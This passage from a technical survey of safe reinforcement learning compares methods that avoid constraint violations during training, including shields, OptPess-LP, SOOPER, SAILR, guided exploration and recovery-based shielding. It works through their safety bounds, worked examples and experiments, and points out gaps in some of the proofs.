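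In a cliff world where the agent slipped with probability 0.1, Pranger and Könighofer compared shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 to unshielded training, over five runs each. The shielded agents fell only a few times and earned high rewards early, while the unshielded agent kept falling throughout training. In a second world with a patrolling opponent, an agent shielded with a threshold of zero quickly learned to reach the goal, while the opponent kept catching the unshielded agent.

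These models were correct by construction. TempestPy accepts exact probabilities, not intervals, so a designer who enters rough estimates gets the kind of shield that failed in the experiments with small samples. For events with unknown probabilities, the designer can instead let an opponent choose the outcome, which loses as much reward as using a list of possible successors. TempestPy also has to store every state separately, which restricts it to small models.

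Language-model agents are a much harder case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI asks for safety arguments before training runs continue. An abstract safety model could in principle support such an argument, but the shields above were built for games, grids and a data buffer. An agent that writes and runs code has no short list of state variables, and the chance that a command does damage depends on its exact text. If an episode has 200 actions and the model may misjudge the risk of a single disaster by at most one in a thousand, each transition has to be accurate to 0.000005. Confirming that accuracy for one type of action would take about 600,000 trials, even if no accidents occurred. It seems more realistic to me to model what the agent's permissions make possible, such as which networks it can reach and which files it can change, than to model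 how likely it is to misuse them.

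## Starting from a known safe policy instead of a safety model

A designer who can't supply a safety model may still have a controller that works. For example, engineers at a factory that has run the same cautious routine for years may know its average cost without knowing any transition probabilities. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule-based driving program that keeps to strict speed limits and puts avoiding collisions first. In such cases, the designer can give the agent the conservative policy and its expected cost c⁰. This cost must be strictly below the limit ĉ, because the agent has only the slack, ĉ − c⁰, for trying anything else.

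C-UCRL, an early algorithm without violations during training, was published by Zheng and Ratliff in 2020 for an agent that knows all the transition probabilities and has to learn only the rewards and costs. It keeps to a limit on the long-run average cost with high probability, but Liu and colleagues list its lost reward as growing with T^(3/4) over T steps. OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues built around a known safe policy, also learns the transition probabilities, and its lost reward grows with the square root of T. At these rates, halving the average loss per step takes 16 times as many steps with C-UCRL and four times as many with OptPess-LP.

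### Putting the uncertainty into the costs

AlwaysSafe's test fixes a policy and searches the confidence set for the least favourable model. OptPess-LP plans in a single model, the one estimated from the counts, and raises the costs to make up for possible errors. After N visits to a state and action at a given time step, the margin of error is

β = √(Z/N), with Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ),

and the agent plans with

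pessimistic cost = estimated cost + (1 + HS)β.

The 1 covers error in the cost itself, and HS covers error in the transitions. Each of the S next-state probabilities may be wrong by up to β, and the remaining steps cost at most H, so transition errors can shift the expected remaining cost by at most HSβ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's pessimistic cost is at least its true cost in every episode.

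The pessimistic costs are fixed numbers, so a policy's total pessimistic cost is a weighted sum of its occupancies. One linear program can search all the pessimistically safe policies, so the agent doesn't have to propose a policy, test it and tighten the limit. The program has about one variable for each combination of state, action and time step, far fewer than AlwaysSafe uses, but the safety margin is much cruder.

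### When the agent leaves the conservative policy

In each episode, OptPess-LP does the following:

1. Update the estimates and margins, and calculate the pessimistic cost of the conservative policy.
2. If this is (ĉ + c⁰)/2 or more, run the conservative policy.
3. Otherwise, consider every policy with a pessimistic cost of at most ĉ, and run the one with the highest optimistic return.

At first, the agent calculates that the conservative policy is unsafe because the margins are very large. The agent runs it anyway because the designer already knows it is safe.

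Once the conservative policy's pessimistic cost is below the threshold, it is also below ĉ, so step 3 has at least one policy to choose from and the linear program has a solution. A threshold of ĉ would be enough for that, but the lower threshold, halfway between c⁰ and ĉ, also leaves at least half the slack unused, so policies close to the conservative one qualify too.

In the two-step example, the conservative policy always plays b, so c⁰ = 0, the slack is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.05. Suppose the agent has passed the threshold and pessimism adds 0.04 to the cost of every policy. The agent can then play a in s10 often enough to reach a true cost of 0.06, which earns a reward of 0.16 instead of the conservative policy's 0.10. Once pessimism adds only 0.01, the agent can reach a true cost of 0.09 and earn 0.19.

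The best safe policy may fail to qualify for a long time, because its true cost can equal ĉ and pessimism adds some excess e. For their proof, Liu and colleagues consider a mixture that follows the best safe policy with probability γ and the conservative policy otherwise. Its pessimistic cost is at most

γ(ĉ + e) + (1 − γ)(ĉ − slack/2),

which is within ĉ if γ = slack/(slack + 2e). With an excess of 0.5, a slack of 1 allows the mixture to use the best safe policy half of the time. A slack of 0.1 allows it only one time in eleven.

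If the conservative policy earns nothing, the mixture earns only the share γ of the best safe return. The usual argument for optimism needs a predicted return at least as high as the best safe return, so the reward estimates have to make up the missing share. Liu and colleagues therefore use

optimistic reward = estimated reward + (1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/slack)β.

The last term in the bracket grows as the slack shrinks, because pessimism then excludes more of the best policy. The larger bonus also draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions, and the agent needs data about those actions before better policies can qualify as safe.

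### The price of small slack

With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has no violations, and the reward it loses over K episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most of the order of

(H³/slack) × √(S³AK) + H⁵S³A / min(slack², slack),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The first term grows with the number of episodes, K. It is H/slack times the corresponding term for OptCMDP, so with ten-step episodes and a slack of 1, the guarantee for lost reward is ten times weaker in exchange for no violations. The second term grows with K only through logarithms. Most of it is the bound on the number of conservative episodes, multiplied by H, the most reward an episode can bring.

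Halving the slack doubles the first term. For a slack below 1 it also quadruples the second, because the agent has to know the cost of the conservative policy twice as precisely, and twice the precision takes four times the data. For ten-step episodes with 20 states and four actions, the formulas give:

| Slack | Multiplier of β in the reward bonus | Order of the conservative phase, in episodes |
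|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,221 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 1 | 8,241 | 3.2 × 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 16,281 | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 80,601 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |

The last column is H⁴S³A / min(slack², slack), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a slack of 1, it is 10⁴ × 8,000 × 4, or about 3 × 10⁸ episodes. At one episode per second, the agent would behave cautiously for about ten years before trying anything new.

This figure isn't suitable for planning a schedule, because it is an upper bound for the least favourable environment of that size and the notation drops constants that could be large. The bound is more useful for comparisons. For instance, it improves with slack but doesn't depend on how much reward the conservative policy earns. A designer who wants the agent to start learning early should therefore probably choose the lower-cost of two safe controllers, even if it earns less reward.

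Putting numbers into the rule gives the actual length of the phase. In the easiest case, nothing is random and the conservative policy takes the same ten actions in every episode. After n episodes, its pessimistic cost is c⁰ + 10 × 201 × √(Z/n), which falls below the threshold for a slack of 1 when n exceeds 4,020² × Z. For a billion episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is about 36, so the agent has to repeat those ten actions about 580 million times. If the conservative policy spreads its visits evenly over all 20 states at every step, it needs 20 times as many episodes.

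So the printed algorithm really is that slow, and the margins are to blame. After an action has led to the same place a million times, the agent still adds 1.2 to its cost for possible errors in the transitions, although no real step costs more than 1. Even the two-step example would take about ten million episodes, compared with roughly ten thousand for AlwaysSafe with its theoretical margins. (AlwaysSafe also has the advantage of a safety model that supplies the costs.)

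The safety proof requires only that the pessimistic cost is never below the true cost. A practitioner can therefore keep the rule but calculate the conservative policy's worst-case cost with a more precise method, such as AlwaysSafe's linear program. The bound on lost reward would then need a new proof.

The rule has an advantage over AlwaysSafe's switch because the agent has to become certain only about the conservative policy's own cost, and running that policy collects the data needed for that. In the corridor with ten doors, AlwaysSafe could wait a very long time for data from beyond the last door, because its conservative policy almost never got that far. OptPess-LP can leave the conservative policy without such data, and its reward bonus then favours the unfamiliar states, as far as the cost limit allows.

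### If the designer doesn't know c⁰

Safety doesn't depend on the exact value of c⁰. The conservative policy is safe whatever value the designer enters, and any other policy must have a pessimistic cost within ĉ. A wrong c⁰ changes only the threshold and the size of the reward bonus, so it can reduce reward but not safety. If c⁰ is much too low, the threshold may lie below the policy's true cost, and the agent will never leave the conservative phase.

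Liu and colleagues suggest running the conservative policy until its average cost is at least three margins of error below the limit, then using that average plus one margin as c⁰. Their margin after k episodes is √(ln(2K/δ)/(kH)), which looks like a mistake because it shrinks as episodes get longer, even though the total cost of a longer episode can vary more. A standard margin for a total between 0 and H is H√(ln(2K/δ)/(2k)). In the ten-step example with a slack of 1, this correction raises the maximum number of measuring episodes from 40 to about 20,000. That is still very few compared with the conservative phase, and the agent stays safe while measuring because it runs only the conservative policy.

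### When no safe policy is known

A designer may know that some policy has an expected cost of c⁰ without knowing which one. The agent then has to start with an unchecked policy, so it may violate the constraint in the first episode. For this case, Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which keeps the total violation below a constant however long training lasts.

It is a Lagrangian method, so the agent can plan backwards from the last step without a linear program. After each episode, the agent adjusts the penalty on cost by comparing the estimated cost with ĉ − εₖ instead of ĉ. The tightening εₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number.

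Unlike OptPess-LP, this algorithm underestimates costs, and only the tightening makes it cautious. Over K episodes, the underestimates and the tightenings each add up to an amount that grows with √K. Liu and colleagues made the tightenings large enough to cancel the growing part of the error, leaving only a constant error.

The result is much weaker than it sounds. The constant bounds only the signed total, so cautious episodes late in training can offset dangerous ones at the start. The constant is also huge. With the same ten-step episodes, 20 states, four actions and a slack of 1, its main term is of order H⁵S³A, or 3.2 × 10⁹, before constants and logarithms. No episode can cost more than 10, so the bound rules nothing out in the first 300 million episodes. The tightening takes more than a trillion episodes to fall below half the slack.

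Early in training, a higher penalty weight can even make an untried action more attractive, because the agent subtracts a large margin from the action's estimated cost, which puts the estimate far below zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the limit in the initial episodes. For a real machine, it seems better to put the effort into finding one safe policy.

### Too many states to count

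OptPess-LP keeps a count for every state-action pair, and its linear program grows with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to environments with too many states for this approach. It describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assumes that every transition probability is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. Visiting one state therefore also gives the agent information about others with similar features. The agent's uncertainty about a pair depends on how well its past data cover that pair's features.

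According to Kitamura and colleagues, the best earlier algorithm for handling whole-episode limits in such environments still allowed violations, and its computing time grew as K^H, where K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. For 1,000 ten-step episodes, K^H is 10³⁰. Other methods were fast and safe but applied the limit at every step, which can be too strict. For example, a drone may use a lot of power for a moment, as long as it doesn't empty the battery.

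Kitamura and colleagues replace the linear program with a family of policies that differ in one number, the weight λ on safety. Each policy gives higher probability to actions with a better combined score, which is the optimistic return plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of safety. Before each episode, the agent searches for a suitable weight:

1. Try the largest weight. If even this policy fails the pessimistic safety check, run the conservative policy.
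2. Try a weight of zero. If this policy passes, run it.
3. Otherwise, keep halving the interval between a weight that fails and one that passes, and run the last policy that passed.

With exact estimates, a larger weight would always make the policy safer. Estimates from data can break this pattern, so the search may miss the smallest weight that would pass. This doesn't make the agent unsafe, because it runs a policy from this family only after that policy has passed the check.

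As in OptPess-LP, the agent falls back on the conservative policy only while it is uncertain about that policy's safety. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if the expected sum of the margins along the conservative policy's path is small enough compared with the slack, the policy with the largest weight passes the safety check. Each fallback episode adds data along that path, which limits the number of fallbacks to at most order d³H⁴/slack², times the logarithm of K.

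With ten features, ten-step episodes and a slack of 1, this is 10⁷ before constants, regardless of the number of states. But if the designer uses a separate feature for each of the 80 pairs in the earlier example, it rises to 5 × 10⁹, well above the 3 × 10⁸ for OptPess-LP. The method is therefore useful only when a few features describe the environment.

The lost reward has three parts, again ignoring logarithms:

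H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/slack² + (H⁴/slack)√(d⁵K).

The first part is what a standard algorithm would lose without any cost limit, and the safety requirement adds the other two. Kitamura and colleagues cite a lower bound for one-step problems showing that no algorithm can avoid the 1/slack² in the second part. It is an open question whether the 1/slack in the third part is necessary, although it appears in the bounds of all the comparable safe algorithms they list. For problems small enough to list every state, they also cite a 2024 result by Yu and colleagues that reduces the leading term of OptPess-LP's bound by a factor of √(SH), or about 14 in the ten-step example.

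In several small test environments, Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm committed no safety violations, while the previous best method for such environments did. Their proof covers only one cost limit and a fixed starting state, and it assumes that the features describe the transition probabilities exactly. A designer who relies on a safe policy because nobody could write a safety model may find the features just as hard to justify.

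### Several objectives

Li and colleagues return to environments with a countable set of states, but allow several cost limits at once and several rewards, such as speed and energy use. Usually no single policy is best for every reward, so the agent looks for a safe policy where no other safe policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another.

The agent has to compare safe policies only with one another from the start. Deleting the unsafe policies from an ordinary list of unbeaten ones doesn't work. Suppose there are only two policies, an unsafe one that scores 5 on both rewards and a safe one that scores 4 on both. The list contains only the unsafe policy, so deleting it leaves nothing, although the safe policy is the right answer.

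The CSTRL algorithm takes a set of weights for the rewards and measures how far a policy falls short of the best value a safe policy can achieve for each reward. It then minimises a smooth version of the largest weighted shortfall. A second version explores before anyone has chosen the weights, and can afterwards compute a safe policy for any weights without collecting more data. Both versions use high estimates of the costs and start from a strictly safe policy whose costs are known. With high probability, every policy they run during learning stays within all the limits.

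Li and colleagues also weaken these assumptions. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the agent can estimate the costs and still have no violations. If the designer knows neither, the agent first has to find a safe policy, and the guarantee weakens to a constant total violation. Knowing a safe policy therefore matters more than knowing its exact cost, as with OptPess-LP.

### A safe final policy without safe training

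"Zero violation" can also refer only to the policy that the agent returns at the end. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best safe return. If the returned policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε, the agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. This matches the known minimum for learning without a cost limit, so adding a limit that allows small violations requires almost no extra episodes. If the returned policy must stay strictly within the limit, the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy stays under the limit.

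With 20 states, four actions, ten-step episodes, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, these formulas give 8 million and 800 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. The second number is H²/ζ² times the first because the agent has to plan for a slightly lower cost limit to be sure that the final policy is safe. Lowering the limit by Δ can reduce the return by up to HΔ/ζ, since the agent may have to mix in some of the safest policy. To keep this loss within ε, the agent can lower the limit by at most εζ/H. It therefore has to estimate costs H/ζ times as precisely, which takes H²/ζ² times as much data.

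Neither result guarantees safety during training. Liu, Li and Yang have their agent use low estimates of the costs while it learns, and they measure violations by the signed total, so episodes under the limit offset those over it. In a simulator, violations during training do no harm, and the strict result is the relevant one because the final policy will run in the real world. On a real machine, the agent could exceed the limit in many of those 800 million episodes before it returned its safe policy.

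## Switching within an episode

AlwaysSafe and OptPess-LP choose a policy before each episode and run it to the end. An agent can also decide at every step whether to continue with the greedy policy or switch to the conservative one.

To approve a greedy policy for a whole episode, an agent needs an upper bound on that policy's expected cost that accounts for every state the policy might reach. This bound is hard to calculate for a large neural network whose parameters change after every episode. An agent that decides step by step only needs to know whether the conservative policy could still keep the episode safe after the next action, so it doesn't have to analyse the greedy policy. But the conservative policy must then be safe from whatever state the agent has reached, including states the conservative policy would never have reached by itself, where its past safety record may not apply.

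Control engineers have used this kind of switch since the 1990s in the Simplex architecture. A complicated, high-performance controller runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can still recover. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) names Simplex as one of the ideas behind shielding. In classic Simplex, engineers work out the recoverable region in advance. A learning agent can enlarge this region as it gathers data, because the data reduce its uncertainty about what would happen after a switch.

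Choosing between the policies at each step can also produce better data. In the corridor with ten doors, the conservative policy got through only about once in 1,024 episodes. If the conservative policy always plays b in the last step, a step-by-step test lets the greedy policy open all ten doors and switches to the conservative policy only if the greedy policy would then play a.

### The test in SOOPER

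SOOPER is an algorithm for environments with continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. Wendl and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It starts with a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. At each step the greedy policy proposes an action a in the current state s, and the agent hands over if

C + Q(s, a) ≥ ĉ.

Here C is the cost of the episode so far, and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the conservative policy.

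Finding the worst model in the confidence set would take too much computation, so SOOPER follows the conservative policy in its best-estimate model and adds a penalty at each step proportional to the model's uncertainty there. OptPess-LP raises its costs for the same reason.

The following episode uses invented numbers, with a limit of 10:

| Step | Cost so far | Proposed action | Conservative policy afterwards | Added for uncertainty | Sum | Who acts |
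|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | greedy |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | greedy |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 9.5 | greedy |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 | conservative |

At step 4 the sum is over the limit, so the agent drops the proposed action and hands over to the conservative policy. There is room under the limit for this because the test at step 3 already counted 4 for the conservative policy's cost from step 4 on. The episode's total cost should therefore be about 8, or 9.5 if the model is off by the full 1.5 added for its error.

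The agent has also gathered data in places that the conservative policy would have avoided. If such data later reduce the addition at step 4 from 2 to 0.5, the sum at that step falls to 9.5 and the greedy policy can continue.

### A limit on the average, applied to single episodes

Wendl and colleagues state a safety theorem for this rule: with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode of training. They assume that

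- the dynamics are smooth, with known bounds on how quickly they change,
- the noise is Gaussian,
- the confidence set contains the true dynamics, and
- the conservative policy meets the limit in every model that the agent considers possible at the start.

The theorem applies to discounted cost, in which later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 100 counts for 37% of its value and one at step 300 for 5%, so the limit only weakly restricts dangers late in a long episode.

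The proof also requires the conservative policy, once it has taken over, to keep control until the episode ends. The printed rule leaves this out. It repeats the test at every step, so it would give control back as soon as a proposed action passed.

Even with a permanent handover, the proof has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the limit is 1 and the greedy policy proposes an action with no immediate cost. The action leads with equal probability to a good state, from which the conservative policy incurs no further cost, or to a bad state, from which every policy incurs a cost of 1.8. The sum is 0.9, which is within the limit, so the agent takes the action. In the bad state, it hands over and incurs 1.8. In the good state, it has incurred no cost so far, so the test lets it take another action, with a cost of 0.95. The expected cost of the episode is half of 1.8 plus half of 0.95, or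 1.375, which is above the limit.

The proof bounds the cost of switching to the conservative policy at a fixed time, but the agent switches after bad luck and keeps using up the cost limit after good luck. The example has two discrete outcomes instead of Gaussian noise, but the same selection occurs whenever noise changes the conservative policy's future cost. The expected cost can exceed the limit by at most the amount that a single unlucky transition or starting state can add to the conservative policy's future cost. For a nearly deterministic machine, that amount is very small, and the additions for uncertainty will often cover it.

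The agent could close the gap with a small change, by keeping a running total of the extra cost of its greedy actions and never letting the total exceed the slack. The extra cost of a greedy action is Q(s, a) minus the conservative policy's expected cost from s. By the performance difference lemma, the expected cost of an episode is the conservative policy's expected cost from the start plus the expected sum of these extras, so it stays within the limit however random the environment is. In the example, the first action uses 0.9 of a slack of 1, which leaves too little for the second. With an uncertain model, the agent would need a high estimate of each extra. The risk budget in probabilistic shields has a similar effect, because a large budget for the bad state leaves less for the good one.

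SOOPER's test can also be stricter than the limit requires. In the two-step example, action a costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, so the agent switches to the conservative policy whenever the greedy policy draws a, even if that is rare. It earns 0.1, while the best safe policy earns 0.2. If the test used the action probabilities instead of the drawn action, the agent could play a in s10 one time in ten and earn 0.19. The problem matters less when the limit is many times the cost of a single step.

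### What the agent learns from a handover

The greedy policy trains on simulated episodes in the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without causing harm. The designer has to decide what happens in the simulation when the real agent would have handed control to the conservative policy, and this choice affects which actions the greedy policy learns to propose.

Suppose a direct route would earn 10 if the greedy policy could finish it, but it has to hand over to the conservative policy partway. The greedy policy earns 1 before the handover and the conservative policy earns 2 after it, for a total of 3. A detour that never triggers a handover earns 6. If the simulation leaves out handovers, the greedy policy learns to take the direct route for its 10, but in reality keeps getting 3.

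SOOPER ends the simulated episode at the handover and gives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from there. The direct route is then worth 3, so the greedy policy learns the detour. Earlier methods, including SAILR (discussed below), also end the episode but let the programmer choose the final reward. A final reward of zero would make the direct route worth 1. The policy would still correctly learn the detour here, but if the detour earned only 2.5, the policy would choose it even though the direct route, including the handover, is worth more.

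If the confidence set is correct, a policy's return in this planning model under the true dynamics is at most what the real agent would earn with that policy, because the payment is a low estimate. The planning model also has no cost limit, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work on it. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent still incurred high costs in two tasks, a pole-balancing problem and a simulated race car. With the early endings in place, the agent relied on the conservative policy less and less as training went on.

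An agent that avoids handovers may also avoid places where it would learn something useful. The best safe policy may fail the test at first only because the model is uncertain, and the agent then has to collect data in regions that don't look rewarding. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the reward for actions whose outcome the model can't predict well. The bonus is meant to help the agent find better rewards and to enlarge the set of policies that pass the test.

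Several earlier methods first explore without regard to reward until the safe set is large enough, and only then start on the task, so returns during exploration can be arbitrarily poor. By using a single objective, Wendl and colleagues could bound the reward lost over all of training. The size of the bonus still matters. In the pole-balancing task, a small bonus left the safe set too small, and a large one made the agent spend too many episodes exploring.

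### How much reward the agent loses

The second theorem bounds the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, by the order of

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ measures how much about N log N observations could reveal about the dynamics. The bound is informative only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does for very smooth dynamics. Otherwise it grows at least as fast as N, and the average loss per episode need not shrink.

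The proof needs two further conditions on the conservative policy. One is that its cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. If its cost is higher from some states, Wendl and colleagues say that the agent converges only to the best policy from which it can still hand over safely.

The conservative policy must also choose its actions with some randomness, so that every action has a chance of being taken, because after a handover the agent observes the effects of that policy's actions instead of the ones it wanted to try. The bound includes a factor for this, which depends on the spread (standard deviation) of the conservative policy's actions. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the spread is 1, the exponential part of the factor is about 7. With a spread of 0.2, it is about 5 × 10²¹. A policy with a wide spread meets the theorem's requirement more easily but is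 probably a worse driver.

The proof also assumes that the best safe policy would pass the test in every episode if the agent knew the dynamics. It infers this from the policy's expected cost being strictly below the limit, which is enough on average but not in every episode. In the two-step example, a policy that plays a in s10 slightly less often than one time in nine has an expected cost strictly below the limit, yet the test still blocks a. The example is too simple to meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, but those conditions don't seem to remove the problem. An agent facing this problem would lose about 0.1 in every episode, however much data it had.

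### From simulators to a race car

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the theory's smooth models with an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts the next state, and the agent treats their disagreement as its uncertainty. The ensemble makes the method practical for complex tasks, and they found its uncertainty estimates reliable. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, so the theorems don't cover these runs even where the proofs hold.

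The main comparison used five simulated tasks. In each, Wendl and colleagues trained a conservative policy under one set of dynamics and let the agent continue training under another. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two common algorithms for constrained learning, all starting from the same conservative policy, over five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks. It earned at least as much as any competitor that also did.

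The costs in these comparisons are averages over 128 episodes, which is the right measure for a limit on expected cost. The result also held when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1. This is some evidence that the gap in the safety proof does little harm in such tasks, though the harm would not show if the conservative policies kept costs well below the limit.

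In another task, the agent had to swing up a pole using only camera images, three greyscale frames of 64 × 64 pixels at a time. The image encoder came from earlier training under different dynamics, and SOOPER trained its model on the encoder's output. SOOPER again stayed within the safety limit and came close to the best possible return.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which the agent steered 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in the steering and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. The conservative policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the agent learned to earn roughly twice the conservative policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Few methods in this field have any results on hardware. However, five runs on one track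 can't show that failure is unlikely, and the test was forgiving because a toy car can touch a tyre without serious consequences.

A good conservative policy also helped the agent learn the task. In a navigation problem, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the task within the 200 episodes allowed. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal, but whose only emergency response was to brake, stayed safe and learned slowly. SOOPER used the old policy both as a starting point and for handovers, and learned fastest.

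### SAILR and the cost of each action

SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) hands control to the backup policy when the proposed action looks riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a set threshold. This difference is the extra cost from the repair described above, but SAILR compares it with the threshold one action at a time, so many small extra costs can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred actions could raise the expected cost by as much as 1 without triggering a handover. The designer therefore has to account for the episode's length when setting the threshold.

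According to Wendl and colleagues, SAILR's guarantee for its final policy depends on handovers becoming rare, and the 2021 paper gives no formal conditions under which they do. Although Wendl and colleagues were writing about a competing method, their concern is reasonable, because an agent that needs rescuing in every episode hasn't learned to act safely by itself.

### Guided safe exploration

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a much simpler rule. The student, its greedy policy, acts until the first step that has a cost. The guide, its conservative policy, then acts for the rest of the episode.

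The guide learns in a simulator that provides costs but no task reward, so one guide can serve many tasks. Yang and colleagues reward it for moving around, because a guide that stays safe by standing still would collect little useful data. They prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task if the simulator gives the correct expected cost for every policy and the real task's cost limit is at least as high as the simulator's. As in AlwaysSafe, the simulator can leave out everything that affects only the reward.

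That theorem covers the guide acting alone, not the student's actions before the handover, and the rule takes effect only after a cost has occurred. In the two-step example, it would let the student take action a in s10 every time, at nine times the permitted cost. The rule makes sense only if the limit allows at least one mistake and the guide can recover from the student's mistakes.

In the experiments, the limit did leave such room. A simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards in three environments of increasing difficulty, with ten random seeds for each. On average, the guided student stayed within the limit throughout training. Of the five competing methods, only EGPO also did so, and it had help from an expert that already knew the task. Two standard algorithms broke the limit early and never became safe in the hardest environment. Pretraining them on the guide's kind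 of task didn't make them safe either.

Yang and colleagues also tried lowering the guide's share of control at a fixed rate, regardless of the safety costs. This failed to keep the agent safe in the two harder environments. An agent that collected data only with the guide stayed safe, but its student didn't learn a good safe policy.

A student that the guide always rescues has little incentive to learn to act safely. Yang and colleagues therefore give the student a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would probably choose too. The bonus is large while the student's cost is above the limit and shrinks as the student becomes safe. By the end of training, the student could act safely without the guide, whereas EGPO's learner, which had no such incentive, did not become safe on its own.

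### Recovery-based shielding

A stricter approach asks whether the agent can get back to safety before it takes an action. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, start with a simple backup controller and a region of states in which that controller can keep the system for ever. For each action that the greedy policy proposes, the shield

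1. predicts the next state and draws a region of uncertainty around it,
2. predicts up to N further steps under the backup controller, with a region for each, and
3. allows the action if every region avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the controller's own region.

Otherwise the backup controller acts. It gives control back as soon as a proposed action passes the check.

Here safety means never entering an unsafe state, with probability at least 1 − ε. The shield divides ε equally among the steps of the episode, so in an episode of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.1, each decision may add a risk of only 0.0001. This avoids the gap in SOOPER's proof, because good luck at one step doesn't restore any of the risk already used. It also lets the greedy policy resume control after a handover. The drawback is that a dangerous step gets no larger share of ε than a harmless one.

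The shield applies the same tolerance to every predicted step, so errors of 0.0001 per step could add up to 0.01 over the 100 steps predicted for a single decision. A strict implementation would have to divide each decision's share further, among the predicted steps. The guarantee also assumes that the learned model is well calibrated and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. Although the agent has to learn the dynamics, someone must know enough about them beforehand to build the backup controller and its region.

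Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten tasks. Some of the results at the end of training are below, as average return with the share of safe episodes in brackets:

| Task | Recovery-based shield | Constrained policy optimisation | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
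| Steer round a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Keep a hopping robot upright | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The shielded agent was safe in all ten tasks at this point, though its reward was sometimes much lower as a result. Earlier in training, it entered unsafe states while its model was still poorly calibrated, so the results don't meet the standard of safety from the first episode.

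The hopping robot earned its perfect score with the shield intervening at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the greedy policy never acted. The return is exactly the bonus for staying upright that long. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller, which is linear and can stabilise the robot only close to a standing position. A conservative policy that works only in such a small region keeps the agent safe but prevents it from learning anything.

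In this method, handovers also affect what the greedy policy learns. When a simulated run becomes unsafe, the training method ends it and sets all later rewards to zero. This discourages unsafe behavior only if the later rewards would have been positive. On the cliff grid, every move has a reward of −1, so ending a run early would increase the total reward. In the tasks where reward and safety conflict, the greedy policy was still unsafe on its own at the end of training, so the shield has to stay in place afterwards.

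*RECREG*, by the same two researchers, trains a backup policy alongside the greedy one instead of requiring a ready-made backup controller. The backup policy learns only to avoid violations, and a violation counts the same whether it comes early or late. The agent takes a proposed action if the probability of a later violation under the backup policy is below that step's share of the permitted risk. This is safe from the start of training if the transition probabilities are known. Otherwise, the agent must first learn both the risks and the backup policy.

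### When nobody resets the machine

SOOPER and the guide keep control until the episode ends and someone resets the agent. A drone in flight can't be reset this way. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) requires every plan to end in a known safe set under every model in the confidence set. The agent carries out only the beginning of each plan before making a new one, so it must always be able to return to the safe set but seldom has to.

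Each plan also aims for a state where the agent expects to learn something under at least one plausible model. The drone either reaches that state and collects the intended data, or ends up somewhere else, in which case the difference shows where the model was wrong.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, if the noise is bounded and the dynamics are smooth, then with high probability the agent stays safe throughout and comes close to the best return in finite time. "Best" here means best among the policies that the agent can reach by gradually changing one it already knows to be safe. If the best policy overall can be reached only through unsafe ones, the agent won't find it.

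## When reward and safety conflict

A safety limit costs an agent a lot of reward in some tasks and none in others. Three cases are worth telling apart before training starts:

- A limit is loose if the policy with the highest return is within it anyway. The plain safety test is then good enough.
- A limit is binding if the policy with the highest return is over it. The best safe policy then uses the whole allowance, so the agent needs tightening.
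- A limit is aligned with the reward if the actions it discourages would also have earned little. It can then speed up learning.

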